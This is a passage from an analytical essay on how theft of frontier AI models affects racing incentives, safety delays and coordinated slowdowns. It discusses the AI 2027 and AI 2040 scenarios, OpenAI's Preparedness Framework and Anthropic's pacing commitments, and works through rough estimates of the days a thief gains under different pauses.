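Others in the discussion objected that stealing a model, unlike counting a rival's weapons, gives a country what its rival has built. A stolen model can also help build the next one, whereas warheads do little to help produce more warheads. Countries can stop building warheads once they have several thousand, because that many are about as useful as a much larger number. If a country stole a powerful model and didn't develop it further, its rival might still do so.

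One proposal would give rivals limited access to a model through an interface, so they could test it without getting the weights. The sceptic replied that nobody could be sure the interface ran the owner's best model, or that the owner hadn't weakened it for the test. The sceptic did accept that spreading a model that can do AI research is dangerous, because more of the world's computing power can then go into improving it.

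The argument for calm holds only if each side can see the other's work, and theft usually lets only the thief do so. The thief learns exactly how good the victim's model is, but the victim learns nothing about the thief's progress or how much safety work the thief has dropped. The victim's uncertainty matters more, because the victim is the one deciding whether to cut its safety work.

If a thief can copy every new model as soon as it is finished, a victim that drops its safety work to move faster gains no lasting lead over that thief. It only gives the thief better models sooner. Faster research helps the victim only after it has stopped the next theft.

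### *AI 2027* and its authors' later plans

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a Chinese developer with less computing power than the leading American one steals a model to stay close. The six-month Chinese lag before the theft comes from Dean's *Security Forecast*, which accompanies the scenario.

The story then has two endings, one in which the American project keeps racing and one in which it slows down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes them as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

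In the ending where the project slows down, the American government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to reallocate computing power. If a victim that uses 10 percent of its computing power for safety got twice as many chips, it could raise that share to 55 percent without reducing the amount left for other research. The extra safety work would then give the thief no advantage, provided it didn't also add delays.

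The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since published *AI 2040*, a plan in which the American and Chinese governments both slow down. Superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the two governments do nothing decisive, and in 2040 if they act decisively. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Its members' median dates for fully automated coding now range from 2027 to 2030, and they want aggressive slowing to start at roughly that point.

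They also think the United States could slow down alone for a while. They estimate its lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

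A theft removes most of that year, since the thief already has the victim's best model. But the AI Futures Project argues that slowing down can still protect the lead if the developer uses the time to improve security. American companies can't yet keep out a determined government, so racing to superhuman AI might give China the same AI shortly afterwards. Slowing down first also leaves less for a thief to take.

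As a rough calculation, suppose a second theft would erase a six-month lead. A six-week delay to improve security would then save at least as much time as it takes, on average, if it lowers the chance of that theft by at least 23 percentage points (42 days out of 183). That is a large reduction for six weeks' work, but better security would also protect later models.

### What developers have said they would do

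The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes when OpenAI might lower its safeguards because of a rival. If OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it might adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability. It would have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly admit the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

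This clause doesn't fit a theft well. OpenAI would know how capable its own stolen model was but would struggle to confirm which safeguards a secret thief had dropped. The last condition also bars OpenAI from copying a thief that does no safety work. If OpenAI halved both its safety spending and its gates in the automated example, an equal thief would still gain about eight days per generation, down from 17.

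Another rule in the same document could have the opposite effect. OpenAI counts AI self-improvement as Critical if, for several months, each generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. At that level, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Four weeks is close to the one-month research time in the automated example, so the rule could stop the victim completely just when a thief gains most from each day of delay.

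In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but it has since been more cautious than that decision suggested. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies slow down enough to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting the evaluators, and left the rest to coordination among companies and governments.

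The company went further on 30 November, when it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its latest model, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) makes clear that the delay applies to pretraining, which is part of the research loop, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic has separately paused general releases of new frontier models while it improves its safeguards against misuse.

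*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Amodei's new essay, lists the other steps. Whenever Anthropic finishes training its most capable model yet, it will now wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable, though safety and security teams can use it at once. Dozens of technical staff have moved from the main capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.

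If the six weeks and the full 14 days both delayed the same generation, they would add 56 days to it. In the earlier example at the human pace, a thief with half the victim's research computing power would then gain about 19 days in that generation instead of losing 37. The 56 days are an upper limit, because other research continues during both delays, but they are far more than the five to seven days estimated earlier for a thief that steals from Anthropic. The six weeks may not recur, but Amodei has said he could extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him.

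According to Parekh, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of China. The six-week delay therefore uses up 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. Anthropic accepted the delay partly to make its weights harder to steal.

There is a limit to what Anthropic will do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calculates that it would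 add only 84 days over six generations, even if no progress happened while Anthropic waited.

This record suggests that after a theft, developers would neither drop all their safety work nor slow down drastically alone. They have accepted delays of weeks without waiting for rivals, but they want any longer delay to apply to every developer. None of these decisions followed a theft, so the reaction to a known one could be harsher.

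### A joint slowdown without the thief

In July 2026, employees of these companies asked for a way to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, notes that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary and were not asking for an immediate one.

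Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI supported the effort as a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to prepare.

If all the members of an agreement stop work for 60 days, each one's next model arrives 60 days later, so none gains on the others. A thief outside the agreement keeps working and gains 60 days on all of them, regardless of how many chips it has. If the members work at half speed for those 60 days instead of stopping, the thief gains 30 days.

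Many slowdowns are less strict than their length suggests. During a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, developers can still do research with their older models. The table uses the earlier formula for such delays and assumes that research takes about five months.

| Waiting period | Thief's gain if the new model makes research 25 percent faster | If it doubles the speed | If research stops completely |
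|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 90 days |

The AI Futures Project's proposals for American developers would have much larger effects. One would require them to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. The remaining 5 percent could go to making models more capable, and the group assumes that the safety research would add as much to capabilities as that 5 percent does. A developer that used to spend half its computing power on capability research would then have the equivalent of a tenth going to it. A thief with a fifth of the computing power that the developer used to spend on capability research would match that amount, even before counting any gates.

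Another proposal would bar developers from using models less than nine months old for AI research, but a thief could use the stolen model immediately. If that model made research twice as fast as a nine-month-old one, the thief could keep pace with the victim using a quarter of the computing power the victim devotes to capability work at λ = 0.5, or half at λ = 1.

The thief's gain would be somewhat smaller in practice, because developers that slow down make fewer discoveries for it to copy. Gaining days also doesn't immediately put a weak thief ahead. In the forum scenario, the thief needs 20 months to build its next model and the victim needs four. If the victim restarted at full speed, the forum's members could pause for up to 16 months and the victim would still finish first. At λ = 0.5, the thief would need only about nine months, so the members could pause for only about five months.

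The AI Futures Project similarly argues for slowing down in the United States alone, since American developers could speed up again if China was about to overtake them. That only works against a secret thief if someone can see how far the thief has got. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying what each side is doing.

Verification would have to cover chips as well as the companies that sign. The AI Futures Project warns about "dark compute", computing power outside any international agreement, and wants governments to start limiting it now. The less of it a thief can use, the longer a pause can safely last. If the thief in the scenario had a tenth of the victim's computing power instead of a fifth, it would need 40 months for its next model at λ = 1, and the pause could last three years instead of 16 months. At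 λ = 0.5, the pause could last between eight and nine months. Both are too short for the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*, which could hold only if the agreement also covered the thief or kept it from getting that many chips.
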